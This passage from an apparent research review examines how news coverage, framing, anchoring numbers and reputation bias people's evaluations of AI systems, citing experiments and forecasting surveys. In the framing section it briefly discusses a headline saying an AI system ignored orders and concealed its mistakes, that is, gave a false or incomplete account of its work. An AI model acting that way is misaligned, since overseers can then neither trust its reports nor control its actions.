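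Projection can also make people trust an AI too much. In another experiment, 117 participants chose between an AI and humans for two sets of problems. The AI solved 66% of each set, while humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, so the best choice was to use the AI only for the hard set. When the researchers presented the AI as a humanlike assistant called Morgan, 34% of participants gave it both sets, compared with 15% when they presented it as a black box. The share who made the best choice was 55% with Morgan and 73% with the black box. An earlier, larger sample also showed less over-reliance on the black box, but no increase in the share who made the best choice. All these participants were generalising between tasks for a single system. It is plausible that an absurd failure also does more damage to the reputation of other systems, but Dreyfuss and Raux did not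 test this.

The experiments closest to an actual audit are in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (Müller, 2025). Müller asked three groups of 33 laypeople to rate an AI that was supposed to highlight every person near a railway track. The AI was simulated, so Müller could choose which people it missed. In the first experiment, participants rated the AI 95.0 out of 100 when it detected everyone, 66.2 when it missed people who were hard to see (for example, because something partly hid them), and 53.9 when it missed people in plain view. Most of the drop came from missing anyone at all, and missing someone obvious lowered the rating by a further 12 points.

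Danger affected the ratings even more. When the AI missed a hard-to-see person on the track close to the train, its rating fell to 36.3, compared with 81.9 when the person was far away and off the track. Müller had told participants that the AI's only task was to detect people and that it could not assess danger, but they were apparently rating how well it would prevent collisions. Collision risk is a sensible concern for whoever decides whether to run the train, but including it distorts a measurement of how well the AI detects people. A tester who has just read about a fatal accident could easily rate an AI on danger instead of detection too.

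Asking for one overall score also made the ratings harsher. When the AI missed people in plain view, participants' scores for the ten separate images averaged 69.0, but their scores for the whole sequence averaged 53.9. Müller acknowledges that hard-to-see people were often further from the train, so the ratings may reflect danger as well as visibility, and that railway or AI experts might have rated differently.

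Journalists, too, are more likely to write about absurd or dangerous failures. If these findings carry over to news readers, the stories evaluators are most likely to see are also the ones they are most likely to give too much weight when estimating how often a system fails.

### When algorithms are the usual choice

How harshly people judge an algorithm's error depends partly on whether they see algorithms as the normal way to do the job. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, tested this in two experiments with 1,199 participants, neither preregistered. In one, an admissions officer or an algorithm failed to spot 16 of 30 applicants who would later drop out of college. In the other, a human inspector or an algorithm missed 12 of 30 faulty loudspeakers. The researchers presented either humans or algorithms as the conventional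 choice by saying that they had done the job for ten years, that 85% of the field used them and that the system depended on them.

When using humans was the convention, participants judged the algorithm's errors more severely than identical human errors, by 0.78 points on a six-point scale in the admissions case and 0.69 in the loudspeaker case. When using algorithms was the convention, the gaps shrank to 0.31 and 0.23. In the admissions case, this was mostly because participants became stricter with the human, whose severity rating rose from 4.23 to 4.60, while the algorithm's fell only from 5.01 to 4.91. In the loudspeaker case, the two changes were about equal.

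Recommendations for the future changed more. When humans were the convention in the admissions case, 55% of participants still recommended humans after the officer made errors, but only 11% still recommended algorithms after the algorithm did. When algorithms were the convention, the figures were 18% and 19%. In the loudspeaker case, the preference reversed, and 31% still recommended algorithms after the algorithm failed, while 7% still recommended humans after the human failed. Some of this is reasonable, since ten years of widespread use is some evidence, though weak, that a method works, and replacing something a system depends on is expensive.

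Tariq and colleagues asked only about the system that had failed, so their results don't show that familiarity reduces transference to other systems. The results do give evaluators a reason to be careful when comparing an AI product with the human process it would replace, because people can judge whichever process is established more leniently than it deserves.

### When transference is justified

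Whether transference is a mistake depends on how likely the second system is to share the cause of the first one's failure. Let *b* be the base rate of the fault among comparable systems, and let *s* be the chance that the second system has inherited this fault from a source that it shares with the first. If there is no inherited fault, the second system still has the ordinary chance *b* of having the fault for reasons of its own. After a confirmed failure in the first system, then:

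probability that the second system has the fault = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *b*

Suppose the base rate is 10%. If the systems are unrelated, *s* is close to zero, and the probability that the second system has the fault stays close to 10%. If they run identical software and the fault is in that software, *s* is close to one, and the second system almost certainly has the fault too. Waymo's software recall relied on this reasoning and did not require footage of each car passing a school bus.

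The state agencies in Longoni and colleagues' experiments are unlikely to have similar systems because, as the researchers point out, agencies either hire various contractors or build their own. A failure in Arkansas may still be slight evidence about Kentucky's system, for instance if both states rushed to automate or both found the benefit rules hard to put into code. But these problems affect clerks as well, so they do little to justify reacting more strongly to an algorithm's failure than to a clerk's.

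It would be unfair, though, to call the participants irrational. Those in Studies 1a to 1c were not told whether the second state used the same software, and they could reasonably allow some chance that it did. In Study 3, people who learned that the systems differed stopped treating them alike, which suggests that they did not hold a stubborn prejudice. The researchers also measured the gap between ratings of algorithms and ratings of people without comparing either rating with a correct answer, so the size of the gap does not show how wrong the participants were.

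Products built on the same AI model fall between these cases. Imagine two legal research assistants from different companies that both use the same language model. The first invents a court case. The fault might come from the model or from the first company's search software. Even if it comes from the model, the second company may check every citation against a database before showing it to the user. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 60% chance that the fault came from the model, and a 50% chance that such a fault would get past the second company's checks. Then *s* is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and the probability that the second product has the fault rises from 10% to 37%. That would justify testing the second product's citations first, but not failing it without a test.

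Neither Longoni and colleagues nor Manoli and colleagues told participants that two products ran on the same model, so their experiments do not show whether people would generalise more in that case, as they should. The reassurance that worked in Study 3 could then mislead people, because a vendor might truthfully say that a different company built the product that failed but leave out that both companies license the same model. Before deciding how much weight to give a story, an evaluator needs to find out which model and version each product uses, and what each company has added to it.

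If five products built on one model all invent court cases, the reports are strong evidence of a fault in that model, so a sixth product that uses it deserves suspicion. The reports are much weaker evidence about products built on other models, because the shared model may have caused all five failures.

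## How the framing of AI coverage changes opinions and risk judgements

A news story about the system under review can affect an evaluator differently depending on how the journalist presents it. A profile of a medical chatbot, for example, might open with a patient it helped or with one it misled. Researchers have tested such choices mostly on the public. Opinions usually shifted only slightly when the texts differed by a sentence or in their wording, and more when they also differed in their facts.

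### Emphasis, wording and images

Writers frame by emphasis when they stress a technology's benefits or its dangers. They frame by wording when they describe software as thinking and deciding instead of calculating, and by image when they illustrate an article with a film robot instead of a smart speaker. A simple model helps to show how these choices could change an opinion:

opinion = (weight of benefits × expected benefit) − (weight of risks × expected risk)

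Suppose an evaluator rates a diagnostic tool's expected benefit at 8 out of 10 and its expected risk at 6, and gives each a weight of 0.5. The opinion is then 4 − 3, or +1. An article about a missed tumour might make risks seem more important, raising their weight to 0.6 and lowering the weight of benefits to 0.4. The opinion drops to 3.2 − 3.6, or −0.4, although the evaluator has learned nothing new about the tool.

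The article could also report an error rate that the evaluator did not know. If this raises the expected risk from 6 to 8 and the weights stay equal, the opinion falls to zero. The evaluator has learned something, and the change is justified if the error rate is reliable. Or the article might remind the evaluator of a forgotten risk, which can improve a judgement or distort it. Researchers who record only the final opinion cannot determine which of these effects caused the change.

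### Short messages about benefits and dangers

Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, tested emphasis and images together on 1,936 American adults in March 2020. Everyone read a definition of AI. Some also read a "social progress" sentence about AI improving lives and solving the world's problems, some read a "Pandora's box" sentence about dangers that could end humanity, and the rest read both sentences or neither. Participants also saw pictures of virtual assistants, friendly robots or menacing film AIs, or no pictures. They then answered questions about developing, funding and banning AI, and the researchers combined the answers into a support score from 0 to 4.

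Support averaged 2.59 among people who read the progress sentence and 2.41 among those who read the Pandora's box sentence, a difference of *d* = 0.17. With a difference this size, a randomly chosen reader of the progress sentence would be more supportive than a randomly chosen reader of the Pandora's box sentence only about 55% of the time. Neither group differed significantly from the people who read no extra sentence, who averaged 2.50.

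The images had a reliable effect only in combination with the text. Support was highest (2.70) among people who read the progress sentence and saw the virtual assistants, and lowest (2.22) among those who read the Pandora's box sentence and saw the film AIs. These are the extremes of 16 fairly small groups, so the half-point gap probably overstates the effect of adding a matching picture.

An earlier experiment with the same two frames found even less. For *From Skynet to Siri* (2018), Obozintsev edited a *New York Times* article about emotion-recognition software into four versions, which stressed its benefits, its dangers, both or neither. The version that the 176 students read did not reliably affect how safe they thought AI was, how much it worried them or what they expected it to do to society. The only significant result was that the article with both frames produced more hope and enthusiasm,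 which could easily be chance given how many outcomes Obozintsev tested. The experiment was also too small to rule out a modest effect, since it had at best about a one-in-five chance of detecting a *d* of 0.17.

Headlines can change a specific risk judgement without changing others. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom. One group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Compared with people who saw no headlines, this group rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in one experiment and 0.25 in another. The evidence was weaker when the question used a ten-point scale.

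Hoes and Gilardi tested critics' claim that coverage of catastrophic AI risks distracts people from immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and found no consistent evidence for it. In one experiment, people who read headlines about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests and did not recur in the next experiment. All groups considered immediate harms more likely than catastrophic ones.

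### Longer articles and the problem of new facts

Full articles seem to have larger effects. In an experiment with about 3,000 Americans in May 2024, some people read a mock news article of roughly 400 words on either the benefits or the risks of AI, and a control group read only a definition. On a seven-point scale, the benefits article made people's expectations of AI's impact on jobs, health care and other areas 0.40 points more positive, and the risks article made them 0.80 points more negative. The risks article also raised support for federal regulation by 0.21 points, while the benefits article did not reduce it. The researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article but could not screen the control group in the same way, so the groups may have differed in more than what they read.

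These articles also give readers arguments and claims that may be new to them. This is clearest in *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Brauner, Glawe and Ziefle, 2026), an experiment with 1,151 people chosen to resemble the German workforce. Each person read a short article about robots that work alongside people in factories. All the articles had the same picture, but a positive one might predict 30% fewer serious injuries and a negative one 30% more. The paper calls this emphasis framing, but the two articles make contradictory factual claims, and a reader who believes either prediction should change their mind.

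Even so, opinions changed little. Participants rated the positive and negative articles very differently, but their ratings of such robots' overall value averaged 60.0% and 56.8% of the scale respectively, a *d* of about 0.16. Safety judgements changed more, with a *d* of about 0.3. The paper labels these scores as risk, but they make sense only if higher numbers mean safer. Brauner and colleagues also report that the negative articles changed how people combined risks and benefits into an overall judgement, as the weighting explanation would predict, but it is hard to tell what the change was because the paper is inconsistent about the direction of its risk scores.

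The largest effects come from *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025), a preregistered experiment with 2,142 Americans. Some read a paragraph about AI reducing energy use, others read one about AI consuming energy, and a control group read neither. The table shows how each paragraph changed the average answer, compared with the control group, on scales from −100 to 100.

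| Question | Positive text | Negative text |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on the environment | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Government support for AI-enabled heating and cooling | +15.4 | −6.3 |
| Stricter environmental regulation of AI companies | −4.2 (not significant) | +5.4 |
| AI's effect on humanity | +1.8 (not significant) | −10.5 |
| Planned use of AI chatbots | −0.6 (not significant) | −9.3 |

The control group averaged 8.5 on the first question, while readers of the two texts averaged roughly 29 and −21. Those readers averaged above 70 and below −70 when asked what the texts implied about AI's effect on the environment, so they had understood the message but adopted only part of it. Whether the paragraph cited a scientist or a news article made almost no difference.

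These effects also reflect both emphasis and new information. The positive paragraph was about buildings and included an estimate that AI could cut their energy use by about 8% by 2050. The negative one was about AI more generally and compared the electricity needed to put AI into every Google search with Ireland's annual consumption. Few readers would have known either figure. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that the difference in subject could also explain why only the negative text changed expectations about AI's effect on humanity.

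A better test of emphasis would show everyone both figures and vary only the headline or the space given to each figure. Until someone runs that test, the 20-point and 29-point shifts are stronger evidence that people respond to news about AI than that framing misleads them.

### Human-like and mechanical wording

Experiments have found little evidence that words such as "thinks" and "decides" make readers overestimate AI systems, though many critics worry that they do.

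In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) asked 954 people to choose between pairs of fictional products, such as two tutoring apps. One description in each pair used human-like language and the other did not, and the researchers varied which product got the human-like description. Overall, participants were no more likely to trust the product described that way. The effect varied with the product and the type of language. In the first of two studies, for example, people favoured products described as thinking or knowing.

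In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested longer texts for the effects of anthropomorphic language, which attributes human characteristics to nonhuman things. They edited excerpts from published articles about language models or recommendation systems into packets of seven or eight pages. For example, one version referred to how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to the mechanisms behind them. Before and after reading, participants answered questions about topics such as who is responsible for AI harms and whether safety testing works. The researchers excluded anyone who answered fewer than seven of nine comprehension questions correctly, which left 815 people, including 97 who read a different packet about the dangers of AI.

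The researchers used Bayes factors, which here are likelihood ratios that compare an effect of some plausible size with no effect. Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayes factor can provide evidence that an effect is absent. When Hou and colleagues analysed the two technologies together, the Bayes factors favoured no effect for 12 of the 13 outcomes. The result for the remaining outcome, whether AI will match human teachers, was inconclusive. A small effect is still possible, as is one that builds up over months of reading.

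Readers of the "Doomsday" packet, which was about the dangers of AI, became more negative about AI's effect on society (a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change) and less confident in safety testing (a Bayes factor of 37). The evidence on whether they became more afraid of losing control of AI was inconclusive.

The result on safety testing is less secure than its Bayes factor suggests, because participants answered different questions about testing before and after reading. The other groups answered the same questions as the Doomsday readers, but the researchers compared the Doomsday readers only with their own earlier answers. If the later questions invited more pessimistic answers, confidence would have appeared to fall even if reading had no effect. The comparison between human-like and mechanical wording doesn't have this problem because it compares one group's change with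 another's.

A broader change in presentation can have a larger effect. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) showed 470 people without specialist knowledge either no video or a video of up to five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. Those who watched the companion video rated the models' mental capacities, such as having intentions, at 2.76 out of 7 on average, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. The effect appeared again nine months later among 604 new participants. But the companion video did not increase trust in the models' answers, and its viewers trusted those answers less than viewers of the tool video did.

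This fits with Hou and colleagues' result, because the videos differed in content as well as in vocabulary. News about incidents often combines human-like wording with differences in content. NDTV's headline "Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes" uses human-like verbs, but "concealed" also implies that the system gave a false or incomplete account of its mistakes, which "failed to report" doesn't necessarily imply. An auditor who objects only to the human-like style could miss a claim worth checking against the logs.

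### A survey before and after a talk

In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk at Harvard University on the case that advanced AI could cause human extinction. The physicist Greg Kestin then raised counterarguments in a conversation with Soares, and the audience asked questions afterward. The event lasted about an hour. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after it.

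Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 participants, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the shift, because participants chose from seven ranges and the median moved up by only one.

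People who said they had known little about the subject moved most, by 12 points on average. None of the ten self-described experts moved up, and two moved down. This pattern is consistent with newcomers learning arguments that the experts already knew. However, ten people are too few to establish how experts react. Participants also rated their familiarity only after the event, when the talk might have changed their idea of what counts as knowing a lot.

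The survey shows that many attendees gave higher estimates an hour later. It had no control group, so it cannot separate the effect of the arguments from the effects of social pressure or of answering the same question twice. About 180 people had chosen to attend a talk on this subject, and only half of them are in the results. Those who left early may have been less persuaded. The speaker was one of the two researchers. Nobody knows the true probability, so the survey cannot show whether the new estimates were more accurate.

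### From opinions to scores

None of these researchers followed participants beyond a single session or event. Chen and colleagues tested two different groups nine months apart, so their results show that the video still worked on new viewers, not that the original viewers kept their beliefs. An evaluator who reads an alarming article on Monday may have largely forgotten it by Friday. But evaluators who follow AI news see such articles every week, and measuring the effect of one article may understate the effect of hundreds.

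Even a lasting change of opinion may not affect the scores a rater gives. In Brodeur and colleagues' experiment, the negative text moved beliefs about AI and the environment by 29 points but support for regulation by only 5. Checking a chatbot's arithmetic against an answer key has even less to do with the subject of most AI news, and the key leaves the rater little room for opinion.

Framing can influence an assessment more when the assessment depends more on judgement. Suppose a rater marks 200 answers, using an answer key for 180 and judgement for the other 20. If alarming coverage makes the rater fail 5 more of the 20, the score falls by 2.5 percentage points. If all 200 answers depended on judgement and the rater became stricter to the same degree, the score would fall by 25 points. Auditors who decide how severe a newly discovered fault is, or which risks to test first, are closer to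 the second case.

Framing may also affect how carefully people check an answer. In their second experiment, Chen and colleagues asked participants factual questions and showed them a language model's answers, half of which contradicted themselves. People who had watched the video presenting language models as machines were less likely to accept the contradictory answers, so the framing seems to have improved their judgement. The participants were laypeople doing a simple task, but paid raters also have to spot contradictions.

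## How earlier numbers and verdicts anchor later assessments

News about AI often includes numbers, such as an expert's estimate of a 10% chance of disaster or the predicted year when machines will be able to do every job. An evaluator who later has to produce a number may anchor on the published one, which can depend heavily on the wording of the question the forecaster answered.

### Measuring the pull of a number

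In their wheel-of-fortune experiment, Tversky and Kahneman first asked participants whether the right answer was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and only then asked for an estimate. Many later experiments use the same design. Two groups answer identical questions after seeing different, randomly assigned anchors. The anchoring index expresses the gap between their estimates as a fraction:

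anchoring index = difference between the groups' medians ÷ difference between the anchors

An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the estimates were as far apart as the anchors. The index for the wheel experiment is (45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10), or about 0.36.

Suppose forecasters estimate the chance that a new model will contribute to a serious cyberattack within a year. Half read an article that quotes an expert's estimate of 10%, and the other half read the same article with the estimate changed to 60%. If the two groups' median estimates are 22% and 37%, the index is 15 ÷ 50 = 0.30.

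The index doesn't show whether the forecasters made a mistake. Suppose they simply average their own view with the expert's:

final estimate = (1 − *w*) × own estimate + *w* × anchor

If people's own estimate is 27% and the weight *w* is 0.30, this gives about 22% for one group and 37% for the other. In this model, the index equals the weight people give the anchor. They should give no weight to a number from a wheel and more to the view of an expert who has tested the AI model, perhaps more than 0.30. But a forecaster who has already taken that expert's evidence into account should not count it again.

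Psychologists have several explanations for anchoring. Tversky and Kahneman attributed it to insufficient adjustment, in which people start from the anchor and move away from it but stop too soon. Someone who starts at 60% might stop at the highest figure that seems plausible, while someone who starts at 10% might stop at the lowest.

Another explanation is selective recall. Asking whether the risk is above 60% makes people think of reasons it could be that high, such as recent attacks, and those reasons are still on their minds when they make their own estimate. If this is right, looking for reasons the anchor is wrong should reduce its effect.

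People may also treat the anchor as a hint, because they assume that nobody would mention a number without a reason. This explanation fits news stories well, but it cannot fully explain the wheel experiment, whose participants watched the wheel produce the number. More than one explanation can apply at once. An auditor who learns that last year's audit rated a system "low risk" might revise that verdict too little, remember mainly the tests that the system passed, and also reasonably treat the verdict as evidence.

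### Percentages and odds

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and collect predictions, held a tournament on threats to humanity for experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert gave human extinction by 2100 a 6% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 1%.

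The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, who answered in percentages. In a follow-up, it gave people from the same sample a list of example probabilities, such as 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails and 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning. It then asked them to complete the phrase "1-in-X chance". The table shows their median estimates for 2100.

| Risk | As a percentage | As odds, with examples | Percentage answer is higher by a factor of |
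|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The difference between a 5% chance of extinction and a 1 in 15 million chance would matter a great deal to a regulator weighing costs against benefits. With eight billion people alive, the first amounts to 400 million expected deaths and the second to about 530.

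The institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so it is unclear which change lowered the estimates. Asking for a percentage may make people think of whole numbers between 1 and 99, while the examples may have drawn their attention to much smaller probabilities. Participants had also answered once before and may have reconsidered. To separate the effects of format and examples, researchers could randomly assign people to answer in percentages or odds, with or without examples.

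Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described another follow-up in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). When the institute removed the lowest probabilities from the list, several participants chose the lowest one left. Karger suggested that they might be badly calibrated, or might only be trying to say that the risk was very low. In the latter case, their answers depended mostly on the list. Percentages can be similarly hard to interpret. In the same interview, Karger recalled that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, had described herself as an optimist about AI causing extinction and then put the chance at about 15%.

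The examples may also have improved people's estimates. A single exchange proves little, but one between Karger and the interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, shows how a relevant number can help. Karger asked for the chance that a person in the United States would die from a bee or wasp sting, and Rodriguez guessed less than one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, Rodriguez reasoned that fatal stings were probably more common and changed the guess to 1 in 70,000. Karger put the answer at around 1 in 50,000.

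Researchers can check an estimate of deaths from stings against death records, but they have no such records for human extinction. The institute's survey therefore cannot show whether 5% or 1 in 15 million was closer to the truth. It is evidence about how a question's wording affects the answers, and nobody should cite either figure as a current forecast.

When a commenter on the tournament announcement asked whether the format had also affected the experts' figures, an institute employee, replying in a personal capacity, said the effect was probably smaller for them because most experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities. The commenter answered that a smaller effect could still be huge. If asking for odds lowered the experts' 3% estimate for AI-caused extinction by a factor of only 10,000, it would become about 1 in 330,000.

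As of September 2024, the institute had not tried the odds format on experts or superforecasters. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal article on the tournament, offers some indirect support for the employee's view. Experts and superforecasters discussed the risks for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, and neither group materially changed the other's views. But people who resist others' arguments may still be sensitive to the answer format.

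According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people who compare odds of 1 in 500 and 1 in 700 may wrongly think the second is more likely because 700 is the larger number. The paper suggests giving statistics in more than one format, such as "5%, or five out of every 100". Someone collecting an auditor's risk estimate could ask for it in more than one format and have the auditor resolve any contradiction.

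### One survey, very different dates

Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has run several surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. AI Impacts randomly assigns respondents different versions of many questions, according to its *FAQ* on the survey's methods. This lets it measure how much the wording matters.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the report on AI Impacts' 2023 survey, found that researchers gave later dates for machines matching people at every task under a "fixed years" format than under a "fixed probabilities" format. Researchers estimate how likely this is within certain numbers of years in the first format, and how many years it will take to reach certain probabilities in the second. The two formats should produce the same forecast. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a separate survey of machine learning researchers, also used both.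 It asked most respondents in the fixed-years format for the probability in 10, 20 and 50 years, and asked those in the other format for the number of years until the probability reached levels such as 10%. Each format shows respondents different numbers, so anchoring could be part of the reason for the later dates in the 2023 survey, though the comparison does not establish this.

Another change of wording made a larger difference. AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would be able to do all tasks, and others when machines could do all occupations. The table gives the year by which the combined forecasts reach a 50% chance.

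| Survey | All tasks | All occupations | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

An occupation seems to be just a set of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The 69-year gap between the two forecasts in the 2023 survey is hard to justify, even if the questions are not quite equivalent. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported a gap in the first survey too, with forecasts of 45 years for tasks and 122 for occupations. A journalist could accurately attribute either 2047 or 2116 from the 2023 survey to AI researchers, but the two dates would anchor readers very differently. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* has since reported the 2024 survey, so the dates in the table are useful for comparing wordings but are not the latest forecasts.

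The 2023 survey also had three versions of its question about extinction. One asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Another specified people's inability to control advanced AI as the cause, and the third added a limit of 100 years. The median was 10% for the version about losing control and 5% for the other two. The general question already includes outcomes caused by losing control, so those outcomes alone cannot be more probable. However, different people answered each version, and when many people give round numbers, a small change in opinion can move a median from 5% to 10%.

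AI Impacts concludes that the median stays at or above 5% across the variants. That is fair for these wordings, but they all asked for percentages, so their agreement doesn't address the problem with odds. AI Impacts answers that objection separately, arguing that someone who believed the chance was 0.0001% and felt they had to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1%, not 5%. It adds that researchers who had thought a lot about the social effects of advanced AI gave similar or somewhat higher estimates than those who had not, although they presumably had more chances to come across examples of rare events. The enormous drop in the institute's survey had also appeared only once, as far as AI Impacts knew.

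The argument about rounding is the weakest of these, because participants in the institute's survey gave a median of 5% before they gave a median of 1 in 15 million. The point about researchers who had thought more is better evidence, but it would be simpler to give the odds version to a random half of the next survey's respondents.

### The disputed 23%

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and others. One question described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In November 2025, a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that even the slow scenario was very fast. In it, AI could handle roughly half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person about eight hours, and household robots could load a dishwasher in some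 homes. Panellists had no option for anything slower, and the critic was concerned that this would bias their answers.

Connacher Murphy, an author of the panel's report, replied that the question asked which scenario would best match reality, so "slow" also covered slower progress, and that the panellists could understand this. Murphy added that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. Even a realistic scenario could push answers upwards if it is the lowest option. The institute could test for this by giving some panellists a different lowest option. Murphy said that the panel was including tests of framing effects.

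The critic also found a mistake in how the institute had reported the answers. The report said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario, but the experts had estimated what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario in 2030. For example, a panellist who gives rapid progress a 10% chance might expect 90% of colleagues to choose "rapid" if it happens and 15% to choose it if it does not. The expected share is then 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 15% = 22.5%, more than twice the probability the panellist gives to rapid progress.

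The institute accepted this criticism and corrected both the report and *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel. The corrected wording is that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario as the closest match. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a survey in April and May 2026 in which the institute asked panellists for timelines for the rapid scenario. Anyone who remembers the original sentence may still think of 23% as a probability, though the experts never gave it as one.

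### Checking an answer that someone else has given

Many evaluators begin with an answer or verdict from someone else, and increasingly from an AI system. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues studied this with 2,784 paid online workers in the United States. Participants saw tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and they judged whether the figure was correct. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves so they could control the errors.

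Half the participants started with three correct figures, and the other half with three wrong ones. Everyone then judged the same seven further figures, four of which were wrong. If first impressions anchored people's judgement of the AI, the first group should have accepted more of the later errors, but the groups did not differ meaningfully.

This is reassuring for tasks in which a rater can check every answer. But participants had to spot the early errors themselves and may have missed some, whereas a newspaper reader learns directly that a system has failed. Beck and colleagues also had no group that worked without suggestions, so their experiment cannot show whether seeing a suggested figure moved people's answers towards it, which would be a more direct test of anchoring.

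The form participants filled in affected their answers. Half of them had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a figure. This group missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, so its overall accuracy hardly changed. An audit form that requires a written explanation for a fail but not for a pass could have a similar effect.

About a week earlier, 1,230 of the participants had completed a survey on their attitudes to AI. Those with more favourable views accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate overall. Sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. Beck and colleagues did not try to change these attitudes, so the sceptics may have differed in other ways, and the study does not show that reading critical news makes people better raters.

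Scepticism also helped in this experiment because most of the seven figures were wrong. Suppose a sceptic catches 80% of wrong answers and wrongly rejects 15% of correct ones, while an enthusiast catches 60% and wrongly rejects 10%. If four in every seven answers are wrong, the sceptic misjudges 18% of all answers and the enthusiast 27%. If only 5% are wrong, the sceptic misjudges 15% and the enthusiast 11.5%. The more reliable the AI is, the more correct answers a generally suspicious rater will reject.

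Professional training does not seem to make people immune to anchoring. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which trained judges showed anchoring. In the paper's own study, 369 people judged debates between AI systems. The way the sides presented their arguments shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points overall, but the effect of anchoring alone was not statistically clear.

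Judges are in some ways a better comparison for auditors than online workers are. A judge setting damages for pain cannot look up the correct amount, and an auditor rating the severity of a new fault is in much the same position. But a judge may hear a figure from one of the parties about the case at hand, whereas a headline about AI in general is much less closely related to the system an auditor is testing.

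### From a headline figure to a score

Suppose an auditor reads in a headline that an expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20%, and a week later rates a company's safeguards from 1 to 10. Several things would have to happen for the headline to change the audit's outcome, and the studies above do not test them together.

For a headline figure to change the result of an audit, the auditor has to remember the figure, or at least the impression it left. In the wheel experiment, participants gave their estimates straight after seeing the anchor, so the experiment did not test whether the effect lasts a week. The figure also has to affect an answer on a different scale and about a different subject. A 20% chance of catastrophe does not correspond to any particular score for safeguards, and it could just as easily make the auditor stricter as more lenient. The effect then has to last through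 days of reading logs and running tests, which give the auditor much better evidence than the headline did. Finally, the score has to move far enough to cross a pass mark or change a recommendation.

Researchers could test the whole sequence by randomly giving auditors an article with a figure of either 2% or 20%, waiting a week, and then asking them all to assess the same test records. The anchoring index would not work because the anchors are probabilities and the scores are not. The researchers would instead have to compare the two groups' average scores and the share of auditors in each who passed the system.

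Anchoring is more likely when an auditor sees a colleague's score for the same system just before giving their own, because both scores use the same scale and are given close together. An audit team can avoid this by having everyone score before seeing anyone else's scores, but it can't control what its members read in the news.

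## How reputation and expectations change ratings of an AI system's work

What an evaluator has heard about a system can affect the score they give it, even when they test it themselves. An evaluator who has heard that a model is brilliant expects good answers, notices the strengths in its writing and gives vague passages the benefit of the doubt, while one who has heard that it is careless looks for mistakes. If a legal chatbot answers a question about a lease with "This depends on local law", the first evaluator may see proper caution and the second an evasion. They are less likely to disagree about the answer to an arithmetic problem, because both can check it.

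Relying on reputation is sometimes reasonable. For example, a citation that an evaluator cannot check is more likely to be genuine if the system has a good record. But the evaluator's score then already reflects the system's reputation, so anyone who later combines the two will count the reputation twice.

### Raised hopes and disappointment

High expectations can also lower a rating. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, describe an earlier experiment with video games. People who had seen good ratings for a game rated it higher if it lived up to them, but were especially harsh if it did not. A simple formula covers both cases:

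rating = actual quality + *k* × (expected quality − actual quality)

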